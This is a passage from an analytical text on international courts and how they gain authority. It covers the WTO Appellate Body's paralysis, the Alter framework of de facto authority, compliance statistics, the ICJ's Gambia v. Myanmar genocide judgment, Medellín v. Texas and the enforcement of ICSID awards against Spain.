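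This finding makes the dispute harder to settle, because if trustees tend to side with the majority, both theories predict what Carrubba and his colleagues observed. Judges may follow the majority because they fear it, because they want their rulings to be acceptable, or because the governments' lawyers made the better argument. In 2016, Olof Larsson and Daniel Naurin made a more informative comparison, between cases in which override was a realistic prospect and cases in which it was not. They found the court more responsive to governments when override was realistic. This suggests that threats have some influence, though much less than principal–agent theory predicts.

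States may also exert control before any case begins. Holmgren and Naurin (2019), in *Justice Delayed*, a draft conference paper, studied the EU court's judgments from 1952 to 2018 and found that the court took longer to decide when the governments that had appointed the judges differed more in ideology. Holmgren and Naurin think governments deliberately reproduce their own disagreements on the bench so that the judges keep one another in check. Slower proceedings are a real drawback, but we cannot infer from them whether the rulings themselves came out differently.

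### How one member stopped the Appellate Body

The WTO's Appellate Body looked like a typical trustee. Its seven members served four-year terms that governments could renew once, and three of them heard each appeal. Its rulings took effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. *The Uniqueness of WTO Court Elections as Compared to other Multilateral Courts* (Dobre and Charnovitz, 2020) compares it with the ICJ, the ICC and the law of the sea tribunal, which all elect judges by vote. The WTO fills Appellate Body seats by consensus, so a single WTO member can block an appointment by formally objecting.

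The United States began to use this power selectively. In 2011 it declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, an American. In May 2016 it blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, citing rulings he had taken part in. Elsig, Pollack and Shaffer (2016), quoted in *What's at Stake with the Appellate Body Reappointment Controversy*, warned that the independence of international judges, at the WTO and elsewhere, was at stake.

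From 2017 the United States objected to filling any vacancy on the Appellate Body. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members expired, and it could no longer hear new appeals. The last member, Hong Zhao of China, left in November 2020. The Biden administration continued the policy. By mid-2025 the United States had blocked a proposal to restart appointments more than 80 times, although some 130 members supported it.

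The US Trade Representative published a report in February 2020 on the government's complaints about the Appellate Body. The United States complained that the Appellate Body often missed its 90-day deadline, let its members finish cases after their terms had ended, reviewed panels' findings of fact, gave opinions on questions it did not need to answer, and treated its earlier rulings as precedents. The United States also argued that the Appellate Body had repeatedly added to the obligations of WTO members, which WTO rules forbid. In the US view, these rulings had restricted the way Washington calculated duties on goods sold at unfairly low prices, made it harder to act against subsidies from Chinese state-owned companies, and made emergency protection of the kind used for lamb almost impossible to justify.

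The procedural complaints had some basis, because the Appellate Body did miss deadlines, partly because appeals had become longer and more complicated. In late 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador to the WTO, drafted a decision that would have addressed many of the complaints. The United States rejected it and said that members first had to explain why the Appellate Body had felt free to break the existing rules.

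The complaints about substance are harder to assess because they concern one of the reasons for having judges. When a judge chooses between two conflicting agreements, one side thinks the judge is filling a gap and the other thinks the judge is adding an obligation. The United States had little hope of finding enough votes for an official interpretation that reversed these rulings, but it could stop appointments on its own.

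Both theories fit this case poorly. Alter wrote in 2008 that courts are so useful to states that destroying one was "off the table". Her fourth step failed because the consensus rule let one government act without any support. But the United States did not turn the judges into obedient agents either. Years of pressure had not produced the rulings it wanted, which is largely why it went further and stopped the Appellate Body from functioning.

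The effect of a deadlock over appointments therefore depends on whether judges whose terms have ended stay in office until they are replaced. Under the ICJ's Statute they do, but the WTO had no such rule. Some trade lawyers argued that WTO members could fill the vacant seats by majority vote under the organisation's general rules. Governments did not try this, and many of them valued having the same veto themselves.

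### Appeals into the void

WTO panels still hear cases, but a government that loses can now prevent the ruling from taking effect:

1. A panel's report becomes binding only when the WTO's dispute body adopts it.
2. Adoption is nearly automatic, but if one side appeals, it must wait until the appeal is over.
3. With no Appellate Body to hear it, the appeal never ends.
4. The report therefore never becomes binding, and the winner cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate.

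Trade officials describe appeals to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases, as appeals "into the void". In November 2022 a panel ruled for the European Union against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore, and Indonesia appealed the next month. In January 2023 the United States did the same after panels ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium. In effect, defendants have regained the power they had under the GATT to block a panel's report.

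The European Union, China and several other members agreed on a substitute in 2020, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It relies on an article in the WTO's dispute rules that lets governments settle a case by arbitration. In disputes with one another, participants promise not to appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases, because that would leave the dispute unresolved. Instead, the losing side can appeal to three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten, who should decide within 90 days. Their award is binding without a vote by the dispute body, so outsiders cannot block it.

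The arrangement almost completely replaces the Appellate Body for its participants, but it does not protect them in disputes with other WTO members. After Malaysia, Paraguay and the United Kingdom joined in 2025, it covered 57 of the WTO's 166 members, counting the European Union and each of its 27 states. The United States, India and Indonesia had not joined.

Governments have rarely used the World Trade Organization's interim appeal arrangement, which produced two awards in its first five years. In December 2022 arbitrators largely upheld a ruling against Colombia's duties on frozen chips from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. In July 2025 arbitrators ruled for the European Union in a dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped owners of telecommunications patents from suing abroad, overturning much of a panel report that had favoured China. The small number of awards does not prove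 that the arrangement has failed, since a government that can no longer escape a ruling by appealing has more reason to settle or to accept the panel's report.

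## When formal power becomes authority in fact

Two courts can have almost identical powers on paper, yet governments may act on one court's rulings and ignore the other's. Alter and colleagues developed a framework in 2016 to describe this difference, and specialists applied it to ten of the most active international courts.

### The two-part test

A court has authority in fact, also called de facto authority, for an audience that recognises an obligation to comply with the court's rulings and takes meaningful action towards giving them full effect. The audience may be the government that lost a case, other governments, national judges, lawyers or campaigners. Researchers apply the test to each audience separately, so a ruling can have authority for a country's judges but not for its president.

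Authority in fact requires both accepting a judgment as binding and acting on it. A foreign minister may call a judgment binding and then do nothing, and a government whose conduct matches a judgment may never have thought about the court. Alter and colleagues understand legal authority to mean that people comply because the court has ruled, regardless of what the ruling says or whether it suits them.

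A losing government meets the second condition if it pays compensation, reviews a law or reopens a case. Full compliance would be too strict a standard, because many rulings require ministers, legislators and local officials to act together, and some of them may refuse. Campaigners can also meet the condition by citing a ruling as binding and stating what the government must do to carry it out.

The framework's main illustration is the *Avena* case. In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ordered the United States to review the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexicans on death row, because American officials had violated their right to consular help. The US government disagreed with the ruling and withdrew its consent to future cases about the consular treaty. But President George W. Bush directed state courts to give effect to the judgment. Alter and colleagues count this as authority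 in fact, although the US Supreme Court later held the directive unconstitutional and only a few state courts and officials acted on the ruling. The classification is defensible, since the president treated an unwelcome ruling as binding. But it sets a low standard, because a court can meet it even when most of the people it meant to protect do not benefit.

Alter and colleagues leave out the question of why people comply. Researchers cannot observe motives directly, and officials may not say what they privately think. But the test probably cannot avoid motives altogether. Under the framework, implementing a judgment counts as implied recognition, but conduct that merely coincides with a judgment does not. To tell these apart, a researcher has to decide whether the government acted because of the ruling. Sometimes the documents settle this, as when a bill cites the judgment, but a government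 that wants to avoid looking weak may change its policy without mentioning the court.

### Five types of authority

The framework has five types of authority, each marked by the audience that accepts the court's rulings and acts on them.

| Type | Audience | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No authority in fact | None | Victims of known violations do not sue, and governments generally ignore the rulings |
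| Narrow | The parties to a case | The losing side accepts the ruling and pays compensation or reviews its policy |
| Intermediate | Likely future litigants, and the officials and judges who apply the rules | Governments change their laws before anyone sues them |
| Extensive | The wider legal field, including lawyers, academics, industries and campaign groups | Specialist lawyers and textbooks appear, and officials discuss likely rulings when they draft policy |
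| Public (or popular) | The general public | Ordinary people accept that the court's rulings bind |

None of the specialists looked for public authority. Alter and colleagues suggest that the highest courts of Germany and the United States may have such authority, but think most international courts are too new and too specialised to have it.

Courts do not always acquire these types of authority in order. Ireland changed its law on prisoners' voting after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the United Kingdom, while the British government was still refusing to comply. The ruling therefore had intermediate authority without narrow authority. A court can also have extensive authority even if the lawyers who accept its rulings as law argue about what they mean or whether the judges were right.

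### What the studies found

Each specialist compared one court's authority in different periods, countries or areas of law, except for one study that covered several criminal tribunals.

| Court | Where authority was stronger | Where it was weaker |
|---|---|---|
| East African Court of Justice | Human rights: extensive authority emerging, but no intermediate authority | Economic law: none |
| OHADA court (African business law) | Formal economy: narrow, intermediate and extensive, within a small elite | Informal economy: none |
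| Caribbean Court of Justice | 2011–14: intermediate and extensive authority emerging | 2005–10: narrow in cases about the regional treaty |
| Court of Justice of the EU | 1970s–1990s: narrow, intermediate and extensive | Since 2000: narrow authority declining in a few new member states |
| European Court of Human Rights | Since 1990: extensive as well, though perhaps shrinking in some states | Cold War: narrow and intermediate |
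| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | Colombia: narrow, intermediate and extensive | Venezuela: narrow at best |
| ICJ, in disputes involving Islamic-law states | Territory: narrow | Diplomatic immunity: none |
| World Trade Organization | From 1995: narrow, intermediate and extensive, but increasingly fragile | Under the earlier trade agreement: narrow |
| International Criminal Court | Cases a state referred itself: extensive, with patchy narrow authority | Cases from the Security Council or opened by the prosecutor: extensive only |
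| Earlier criminal tribunals | Nuremberg: narrow, with growing intermediate authority | Former Yugoslavia: narrow, with some intermediate authority |

The paper groups the causes of this variation under three headings. The first is the court itself: who can sue, what alternatives they have, and what the cases are about. Businesses in East Africa can often solve a trade problem through political connections, so they have little use for a court. The second is the court's constituencies, such as national judges, government agencies, lawyers and companies. Firms in the Caribbean told researchers that they feared retaliation if they sued a government whose market they depended on. The third is politics. The Inter-American Court gained authority quickly after military regimes in Latin America collapsed, because the new governments had little reason to defend what their predecessors had done.

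Judges can influence some of this. Caribbean judges met lawyers outside court to encourage them to file cases, and the WTO's Appellate Body let governments use private lawyers, which helped a specialist trade bar to develop. But judges cannot remove a dilemma created by the subject of the cases. A ruling on a commercial contract is easy to accept because few people outside the trade notice it, but businesses often have other ways to resolve such disputes. Victims of state violence may have nowhere else to go, but the governments they sue have the strongest reasons to resist.

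The findings are limited because the specialists studied active courts, which leaves out most of the dormant ones, and each relied on case studies and personal judgement. Alter and colleagues put less weight on a court's exact level of authority than on whether that authority is rising or falling. They also argued that extensive authority helps judges survive attacks on particular rulings. The Appellate Body is a counterexample, because trade lawyers accepted its authority almost everywhere, but this did not save it once a single government could block every appointment.

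### The Andean Tribunal

The Andean Tribunal of Justice, in Quito, interprets the law of the Andean Community, a bloc made up of Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru. More than nine in ten of its rulings concern intellectual property, mainly trademarks. A typical case goes like this:

1. A company applies to a national agency to register a trademark, and a competitor objects.
2. The agency decides, and the loser appeals to a national court.
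3. The national court asks the Tribunal what the relevant Andean rule means.
4. The Tribunal interprets the rule but does not decide who should win.
5. The national court applies the interpretation, and the agency uses it in later applications.

Narrow authority becomes intermediate at the fifth step, when the agency follows the ruling in cases involving other companies. The agencies did this because their trained staff needed answers to practical questions the written rules left open, and could point to the Tribunal when they disappointed an influential applicant.

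The rulings also helped the agencies against their own governments. Andean countries were under heavy outside pressure to give foreign companies stronger protection than regional law allowed. Alter and colleagues explain that when a government gave way, agencies could rely on the Tribunal's rulings to resist. In 2001, for example, the Tribunal held that Peru had broken Andean law by granting Pfizer a patent on a new use for the active ingredient in Viagra.

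In a 2009 study, Laurence Helfer, Karen Alter and Florencia Guerzovich called the Andean Tribunal of Justice's intellectual property work "an island of effective international adjudication". They found that companies, lawyers, agencies, national judges and scholars in the field habitually accepted the Tribunal's rulings, so its authority was extensive, though only within a small field.

In other areas of Andean law, such as trade barriers between members, the Tribunal has narrow authority at best. It has issued far fewer rulings there and has not built similar relationships with litigants and officials. The judges, founding treaty and procedures are the same, so formal power cannot explain the difference. The explanation must lie in the subject or the audience, though it is hard to say which matters more. Trademark law has a steady supply of private applicants and a specialist agency, and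 it attracts little public attention, while a ruling against a trade barrier may threaten a local industry with allies in government.

The Tribunal also shows that a court can have extensive authority but little power. In the framework, power depends on how many subjects and countries a court's authority covers. The two big European courts have extensive authority over wide areas of law in dozens of states, which gives them far more political influence than the Tribunal, which mostly interprets trademark rules for four states.

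### Authority over how lawyers read the law

Ingo Venzke objects that the two-part test mainly describes the relationship between a court and the parties to a case. In *International Courts’ de facto Authority and its Justification* (2018), his chapter on the framework, he argues that courts influence everyone else through "semantic authority". Courts establish interpretations that other lawyers can hardly avoid in legal arguments, even in disputes that never reach the court.

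This is a serious problem for the test at the ICJ, whose judgments bind only the parties to a case. Lawyers for another government may still study a judgment, build their next argument around it and advise ministers to drop a policy that it makes hard to defend. The judgment has then changed what that government does, although nobody there has recognised an obligation to obey it. The two-part test can count this as authority only by treating the lawyers' caution as implied recognition, which stretches the meaning of "recognition" considerably.

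Venzke also wants to keep authority separate from persuasion. A court has authority over a lawyer who adopts its interpretation because the court said so, whereas a lawyer who adopts it because the reasoning is good has been persuaded, and might have adopted it from a textbook. The two are hard to tell apart in a framework that leaves out motives.

His alternative also has a weakness, since almost any reaction could count as evidence for it. Even a critic who attacks a ruling has treated it as something that needs an answer. The idea can be tested by looking at how lawyers argue when their clients would benefit from ignoring a ruling. The court probably has semantic authority if they still distinguish their case from the ruling, and lacks it if they leave the ruling out and nobody objects. For the losing side, the two-part test remains the better tool, because a government can discuss a judgment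 endlessly without acting on it.

### What compliance rates measure

Compliance is easier to count than authority, and researchers have tried to count it at the ICJ for decades. They usually list what each judgment required, then check treaties, official statements and news reports to see what the parties did. In a 2004 book on the Court's record, Constanze Schulte concluded that states had generally complied with its judgments but had a much poorer record with its emergency orders. The same year, Colter Paulson reviewed the final judgments since 1987 and found mostly good compliance, with some delays and gaps. In 2007, Aloysius Llamzon examined recent cases in which the defendant had not agreed to that particular lawsuit and found substantial compliance in almost all of them.

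Earlier in the Court's history, several defendants refused outright to comply with its rulings. Albania did not pay Britain the damages awarded in 1949 until the 1990s. Iceland ignored a 1974 judgment on its fishing limits, Iran kept its American hostages for months after the Court ordered their release in 1980, and the United States rejected the Nicaragua judgment of 1986.

Measured compliance depends on how and when it is counted. Posner and Yoo report much lower compliance with ICJ rulings than Llamzon does, partly because they counted only full compliance. The Bakassi peninsula case shows the effect of timing. The Court awarded the peninsula to Cameroon in 2002, and Nigeria at first rejected the ruling. In 2004, Paulson could report only that compliance was unfinished. Nigerian troops left in August 2006, before Llamzon published, and the final handover took place in 2008.

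Compliance is best documented for the European Court of Human Rights, because the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe, which represents the member governments, checks what each state has done and closes a case only when it is satisfied. In 2024 the committee received about 990 new judgments and closed about 890 cases. Just over 3,900 were still open at the end of the year, not counting those against Russia. The ratio of closed to new cases is not a compliance rate, because many of the closed cases were years old. Leaving out Russia, which no longer cooperates, also makes the system look healthier than it is.

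Even an accurate compliance rate can overstate or understate a court's influence, because the cases that reach a court are not a random sample of violations. Suppose that governments break a treaty 100 times, that victims sue in the 20 cases where they expect the government to give way, and that it does so in 18. The compliance rate is 90%, but the court has put right only 18% of the violations. If governments instead quickly settle the cases they know they will lose, the judges are left with the disputes that governments care about most, and the rate will understate the court's influence.

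A court's compliance rate also depends on how difficult its orders are to carry out. If governments obey 90% of orders to pay money and 20% of orders to change a law or prosecute an official, a court that issues 90 payment orders and 10 of the harder ones will have a compliance rate of 83%. If it issues 50 of each, the rate falls to 55%, although governments are behaving as before. Cautious judges can therefore achieve a high compliance rate by avoiding difficult orders. Alexandra Huneeus, whose work Alter and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern at the Inter-American Court, where states were less likely to carry out an order the more branches of government it involved.

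A compliance rate is weak evidence of a court's authority unless one also knows which violations never came to court, what the judges ordered and whether the government acted because of the ruling. Comparing compliance with different kinds of orders from one court, such as orders to pay and orders to prosecute, is more reliable than ranking different courts by their compliance rates.

### The Gambia v. Myanmar

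On 19 November 2026 the ICJ found for the first time that a state had committed genocide. The ruling's audiences have responded in very different ways, but two weeks is too short a time to judge how much authority it will have.

In 2017 Myanmar's army carried out what it called clearance operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State. The Gambia, a West African country with no direct stake, sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice in November 2019 on behalf of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. It relied on Article IX of the Genocide Convention, which both countries had joined. In 2022 the Court accepted that any party to the convention may bring such a case, because all parties share an interest in preventing genocide. Eleven other states intervened, according to the Court's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026).

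The International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had killed Rohingya, caused them serious bodily or mental harm and imposed measures to prevent births, intending to destroy the group at least in part. Myanmar had argued that it was fighting insurgents. Justice in Conflict's *What the ICJ's ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (2026) explains that the majority considered genocidal intent the only reasonable explanation of the evidence, and held that a state can have this intent while fighting a war.

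The UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar summarises the orders in IIMM's *ICJ*. Myanmar must:

- pass laws that give full effect to the Genocide Convention;
- investigate everyone reasonably suspected of genocide and related crimes, and prosecute them if the evidence warrants it;
- guarantee that it will not repeat the violations;
- let displaced Rohingya return home safely and voluntarily, and reunite families;
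- compensate the Rohingya.

The Court will settle the amount of compensation in a later phase. Myanmar has two years to report on returns and on its plans for compensation.

The judges refused The Gambia's request to order citizenship for all Rohingya, which they considered beyond what was appropriate. But EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026) points out that the reparation order is also the first the Court has made at the request of a state that was not itself injured. The Court usually presumes that a state will not repeat conduct that the judges have declared unlawful. This time the judges did not mention that presumption and relied instead on Myanmar's continued exclusion of the Rohingya and its persistent denial that any harm had occurred.

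Myanmar's government took part in the Rohingya genocide case until the end, unlike India in the Indus Waters arbitration, but it has not accepted the result. AsiaOne's *Myanmar dismisses UN court ruling finding country responsible of Rohingya genocide* (2026) reported that, the day after the judgment, a spokeswoman for President Min Aung Hlaing called it "unfair" and pointed to the divided vote. The president, who commanded the army in 2017, then told his cabinet that Myanmar would do what was appropriate for a responsible country but would not comply with requirements it considered inappropriate. Newslaundry's *Myanmar vows to defy ‘inappropriate’ measures in Rohingya genocide ruling* (2026) adds that he did not say which requirements he meant.

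This falls short of narrow authority. A government that obeys only the orders it finds appropriate is following its own judgement, not the Court's. Myanmar would meet the test if it accepted the judgment as binding and then took a real step, such as passing a genocide law because of the ruling or opening credible investigations. Credible investigations are especially unlikely while the president is an obvious subject. If some Rohingya return under an unrelated deal with Bangladesh, Myanmar will have complied with part of the judgment, but the Court will not have gained authority.

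Early steps toward compliance also don't always lead to it. In January 2020 the Court issued an emergency order requiring Myanmar to prevent genocide and preserve evidence. That April the office of Myanmar's president, whose civilian government the army overthrew the next year, told officials and soldiers to obey the Genocide Convention and not to destroy evidence. An observer applying the two-part test at the time could reasonably have concluded that the Court had narrow authority. But the Court has now ruled that Myanmar broke the order to preserve evidence.

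Even a willing government might fail to carry out the judgment. In December 2024 the Arakan Army, a rebel group, captured the last government positions along Rakhine's border with Bangladesh, the area from which most of the refugees fled. If the rebels still hold that land when the report is due, the government will need their cooperation for refugees to return safely.

**Other governments.** Some evidence of intermediate authority predates the judgment. South Africa sued Israel over Gaza in 2023, although, like The Gambia, it was not itself the victim of the alleged violations. More such cases would show that governments see the Court as a place to enforce the Genocide Convention. Eleven states also intervened in The Gambia's case. Under Article 63 of the Court's Statute, a state that intervenes over the meaning of a treaty is bound by the judgment's interpretation. Germany was one of the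 eleven, so it has accepted the Court's interpretation of the convention in advance, while Nicaragua is suing it partly under the same convention.

The evidence would be clearer if a government changed its military rules, arms exports or dealings with Myanmar and cited the judgment as a reason. Before the ruling, the Special Advisory Council's roadmap for governments, *Navigating the Forthcoming ICJ Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), recommended that South-East Asian states link regional incentives to Myanmar's compliance and that Bangladesh do the same with the return of refugees. The UN Security Council is less likely to act, since China and Russia support Min Aung Hlaing's government and can veto resolutions.

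The ruling's authority is already strongest among lawyers and campaigners. Rights groups called for sanctions within a day (PBS News, *Rights groups urge sanctions after ICJ finds Myanmar guilty of genocide*, 2026). In *Myanmar* (2026), the International Commission of Jurists urged accountability and reparations on the basis of the judgment. These groups treat the ruling as binding and press for action, which satisfies both parts of the test. In *Repairing a Genocide*, Moffett (2026) welcomed the reparations order but warned that turning it into real redress may be the harder task.

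Critics have engaged with the ruling just as closely. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, argue that the Court's approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and may not strengthen the convention's protections. Their objection is compatible with the Court having extensive authority, because they criticise the judgment as a change in the law that others will have to deal with.

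The Gaza case illustrates Venzke's point most clearly. The judgment does not bind Israel, but Israel's lawyers will probably have to explain why the Court's interpretation of genocidal intent is wrong or does not fit the facts of their case. Justice in Conflict goes further and predicts that arguments similar to Myanmar's will almost certainly fail. That prediction is too confident, because six judges dissented and the Court's membership will change before it hears the full case.

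Hundreds of victims and survivors celebrated when the Court's president read out the finding, but the judgment was meant to help them, so their reaction says little about the wider public. Showing that the Court has public authority would require evidence that ordinary people elsewhere, above all in Myanmar, accept the ruling as binding. Most people in Myanmar probably first heard about it from their government, which called it a "one-sided accusation".

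## How national courts treat international rulings

If a government will not carry out an international ruling, the winner can sometimes ask a national judge to enforce it. The judge must first recognise the ruling, which means accepting that it has legal effect in the country's legal system. Recognition is separate from authority in fact, since a government can act on a ruling that nobody may rely on before a national judge. Once national judges enforce a ruling, it no longer depends on the government's goodwill, because a minister who wanted to ignore it would have to defy the country's own courts.

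Judges' powers depend partly on how their country treats treaties. In Britain the government makes treaties but only Parliament makes law, so judges almost always need a statute before they can apply a treaty. Dutch judges can apply many treaties without one. A treaty rule that people can rely on in a national court in this way has direct effect. The United States falls in between. Its Constitution makes treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", but judges enforce only those they consider self-executing, the American term for treaties that become domestic law without further legislation. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the justices of the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed about how to decide which treaties are self-executing.

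### Binding abroad but not at home

José Medellín, a Mexican who had lived in the United States since early childhood, took part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston in 1993. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required the police to tell him that he could contact the Mexican consulate, but they did not. He first complained about this after losing his appeal, and the Texas courts ruled that this was too late.

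Medellín was one of the 51 Mexicans whose cases the International Court of Justice decided in *Avena and Other Mexican Nationals* (2004). Mexico wanted the Court to annul their convictions and sentences. The Court ordered only "review and reconsideration", which the United States could provide "by means of its own choosing". But the Court wanted American courts to conduct the review, even if a defendant had missed a deadline, and considered the existing clemency process insufficient by itself.

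Medellín then asked the Texas courts to review his case, relying on the *Avena* judgment and on President Bush's order that state courts comply with it. They refused, and in March 2008 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal by six votes to three. Nobody disputed that the United States had a duty under international law to carry out the judgment, but the justices disagreed about whether Texas courts had to comply with it.

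Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with International Court of Justice (ICJ) judgments in its own cases. Chief Justice John Roberts argued for the majority:

1. These words are a promise that the government will act in future. They are not an instruction to judges.
2. The only remedy in Article 94 for non-compliance is the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.
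3. If American judges enforced ICJ judgments automatically, there would be nothing left to veto. The president and Senate that accepted the Charter cannot have intended this.
4. Congress can pass a law that makes the judgments enforceable, but it has not done so, and the president cannot do it alone.

Roberts added that nobody had identified a single country whose courts treated ICJ judgments as binding.

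Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, looked for the answer in American law rather than in the Charter. The Charter's drafters came from countries with different rules about treaties, he reasoned, so they had no reason to specify what national judges should do. He considered the rule on consular help self-executing, and he saw reviewing a criminal case as ordinary work for judges. If two companies let an arbitrator decide whether the word "grain" in their contract includes rye, he argued, they must then accept the arbitrator's reading. He thought American judges should likewise accept the ICJ's interpretation of the consular convention in these 51 people's cases.

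Breyer had the better argument about the veto, which protects a government that has decided not to comply, whereas this president wanted to comply. Roberts also acknowledged that Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, so the United States could still have refused to comply if enforcement were automatic. But under Breyer's approach, senators voting on a treaty could not have known which rulings would become American law. He accepted that some ICJ judgments, such as those about military operations, were unsuitable for judges to enforce, and he would have weighed several factors to decide which.

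Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with much of the dissent but voted with the majority, because he read "undertakes to comply" as a promise to take further steps. He urged Texas to grant the review anyway. Oklahoma's courts had already held a hearing for Osbaldo Torres, another of the 51, and the state's governor had commuted his death sentence, citing the ICJ ruling among his reasons.

Texas executed Medellín on 5 August 2008, three weeks after the International Court of Justice had ordered the United States to prevent it. The court's *Judgment of 19 January 2009* unanimously found that the execution breached this order. It also held that *Avena* did not require American courts to give the ruling direct effect. The United States could choose its method, but it had to achieve the result *Avena* required and could not use its own law as an excuse for failing to do so. If one method failed,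 it had to find another quickly.

The Supreme Court's ruling and the ICJ's are therefore compatible. American judges had no duty under American law to carry out the ICJ's judgment, and the United States breached international law because nobody else carried it out. In 2011 the federal government asked the Supreme Court to delay the execution of Humberto Leal, also one of the 51, while Congress considered a bill to carry out the judgment. The Supreme Court refused, noting that it had rejected a similar request from Medellín when Congress had only introduced a bill. Texas executed Leal, and Congress never passed the bill.

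### Treaties that order judges to enforce

Roberts contrasted *Avena* with rulings that Congress had made enforceable by law. His main example was awards under the World Bank's 1965 convention on investment disputes, known as the ICSID Convention after the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, which it created. Three of its articles determine what happens when a state does not pay an investor:

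- **Article 53** makes awards binding and rules out any appeal outside the convention. The losing side can ask only for the convention's own remedies, such as review by an annulment committee.
- **Article 54** requires every member to recognise an award as binding and to enforce its "pecuniary obligations", the money it orders someone to pay, like a final judgment of the member's own courts.
- **Article 55** preserves states' immunity from execution, the stage at which a creditor seizes property. A judge may confirm that a state owes €100 million and still forbid the creditor to touch its embassy.

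The New York Convention of 1958, which has more than 170 parties, covers a wide range of arbitral awards, including ordinary commercial ones. It requires national courts to enforce awards but lets them refuse on a short list of grounds. A court may refuse, for example, if the agreement to arbitrate was invalid, the tribunal exceeded its mandate, enforcement would conflict with the country's public policy, or a court at the seat (the legal home of the arbitration) has set the award aside. In December 2022 a Swedish appeal court set aside an award of about €53 million that Novenergia, a Luxembourg fund, had won against Spain in Stockholm.

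ICSID arbitrations have no national seat, so no national court can set aside their awards. Mondaq's *Enforcement of foreign arbitral awards in the post NextEra era* describes enforcement of ICSID awards in the federal courts of Washington, D.C., as virtually automatic, while judges there have some discretion over whether to enforce awards under the New York Convention.

### Spain's unpaid awards

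In the 2000s Spain attracted investment in solar and wind power by guaranteeing generous payments. It later cut them, and dozens of foreign investors claimed that the cuts violated the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investments in energy. In June 2018 one Luxembourg company and one Dutch company won €112 million, later reduced to €101 million. Spain did not pay, so the two companies went to courts abroad.

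Spain claimed sovereign immunity, the rule that one state's courts do not normally judge another state. The High Court of Australia rejected the claim in April 2023, holding that Spain gave up its immunity from recognition and enforcement, but not from execution, when it agreed to Article 54. The UK Supreme Court unanimously reached the same conclusion in *The Kingdom of Spain v Infrastructure Services Luxembourg S.À.R.L. and another* (2026), both for this award and for one against Zimbabwe over land it had taken without compensation.

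Article 54 does not mention immunity, but the British judges thought its meaning was clear enough. They reasoned that states had promised to enforce awards in their own courts, including awards against one another, which they could not do if the defendant states were immune. Article 55 expressly preserves immunity only from execution. The judges noted that courts in Australia, New Zealand, Malaysia and the United States agreed.

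Spain's other main argument is that it never validly agreed to arbitrate with investors from other EU countries. This comes from two rulings of the EU court in Luxembourg. The *Achmea* case of 2018 concerned a Dutch insurer that had won €22 million from Slovakia under an investment treaty between the two countries. The EU court reasoned as follows:

1. Arbitrators who hear such a claim may have to interpret EU law.
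2. A national court can refer a question about EU law to the EU court, but an arbitral tribunal of this kind cannot.
3. Nobody can therefore ensure that the arbitrators apply EU law correctly.
4. EU members may not agree to this kind of arbitration with one another's investors.

In *Komstroy* (2021) the court extended this to the Energy Charter Treaty, although the dispute before it was between Moldova and a Ukrainian company. In March 2025 the European Commission decided that paying the Luxembourg and Dutch companies' award would be unlawful state aid. EU law now forbids Spain to pay an award that the ICSID Convention requires it to pay.

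Spain's argument has some force because arbitrators cannot create a state's consent by ruling that it exists. But Spain had agreed that ICSID tribunals would decide on their own jurisdiction, subject to annulment. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia records that an annulment committee again rejected Spain's objection to jurisdiction in one of these cases. According to Transnational Dispute Management's *Baywa RE AG v Kingdom of Spain* (2026), that award was for about €22 million. Under the ICSID Convention, Spain also made promises to countries outside the EU, such as Australia and the United States, and a ruling by the EU court cannot change those promises.

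In August 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held, in a case brought by the energy company NextEra, that American courts have jurisdiction to enforce these awards. Spain asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. The federal government advised against this, according to *Kingdom of Spain v Blasket Renewable Investments LLC et al* (2026), a brief by the investors NextEra and 9REN. The Supreme Court refused Spain's request on 29 June 2026, according to Mealey's *High Court Denies Spain's Petition For Review Of Intra-EU Arbitration Cases* (2026).

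American Legal Blogger concluded that this ended the attempt to use *Achmea* and *Komstroy* to block enforcement in the United States. That is probably right in practice, but a court that refuses to hear a case does not rule on the argument. Spain intends to keep contesting enforcement, according to Law360's *Spain To Seek 2nd Chance In Award Enforcement Cases*.

Four new American judgments against Spain in the autumn added more than €98 million and brought the American total to 13, according to El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026). Two weeks later, El Español's *Singapur rechaza recurso de España y confirma indemnización de 291 millones* (2026) reported that Spain had also lost in Singapore, and that 27 awards worth €1.75 billion remained unpaid. Economía Digital's *España suma cuatro nuevas condenas en EEUU* (2026) put the enforceable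 debt at only about €935 million, perhaps because courts had not yet confirmed every award.

Spain does better in courts inside the European Union. A Belgian court accepted its arguments against Blasket, an investment fund trying to collect on several awards, and Spain recovered €75.7 million as a result, according to Economía Digital's *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables* (2026).

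Creditors who win must still find property they can lawfully seize. This usually means commercial property, since embassies and military equipment are protected. Hanson (2026), in *Spain Faces Enforcement Of €77M Renewable Energy Award*, reported that an American judge had let stand the subpoenas Blasket was using to search for Spanish assets. Article 54 prevents Spain from deciding whether the awards count as debts in these countries, but Spain has still not paid most of them.

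### National courts as partners

National judges ask for many of the EU court's rulings, so the court rarely needs anyone to recognise its rulings afterwards. A judge who is unsure what EU law means can pause a case and refer the question to the EU court, and a national court whose decisions cannot be appealed must normally do so. The national judge then applies the answer, as in the Andean Tribunal's trademark cases. National courts refer more than 500 such questions a year.

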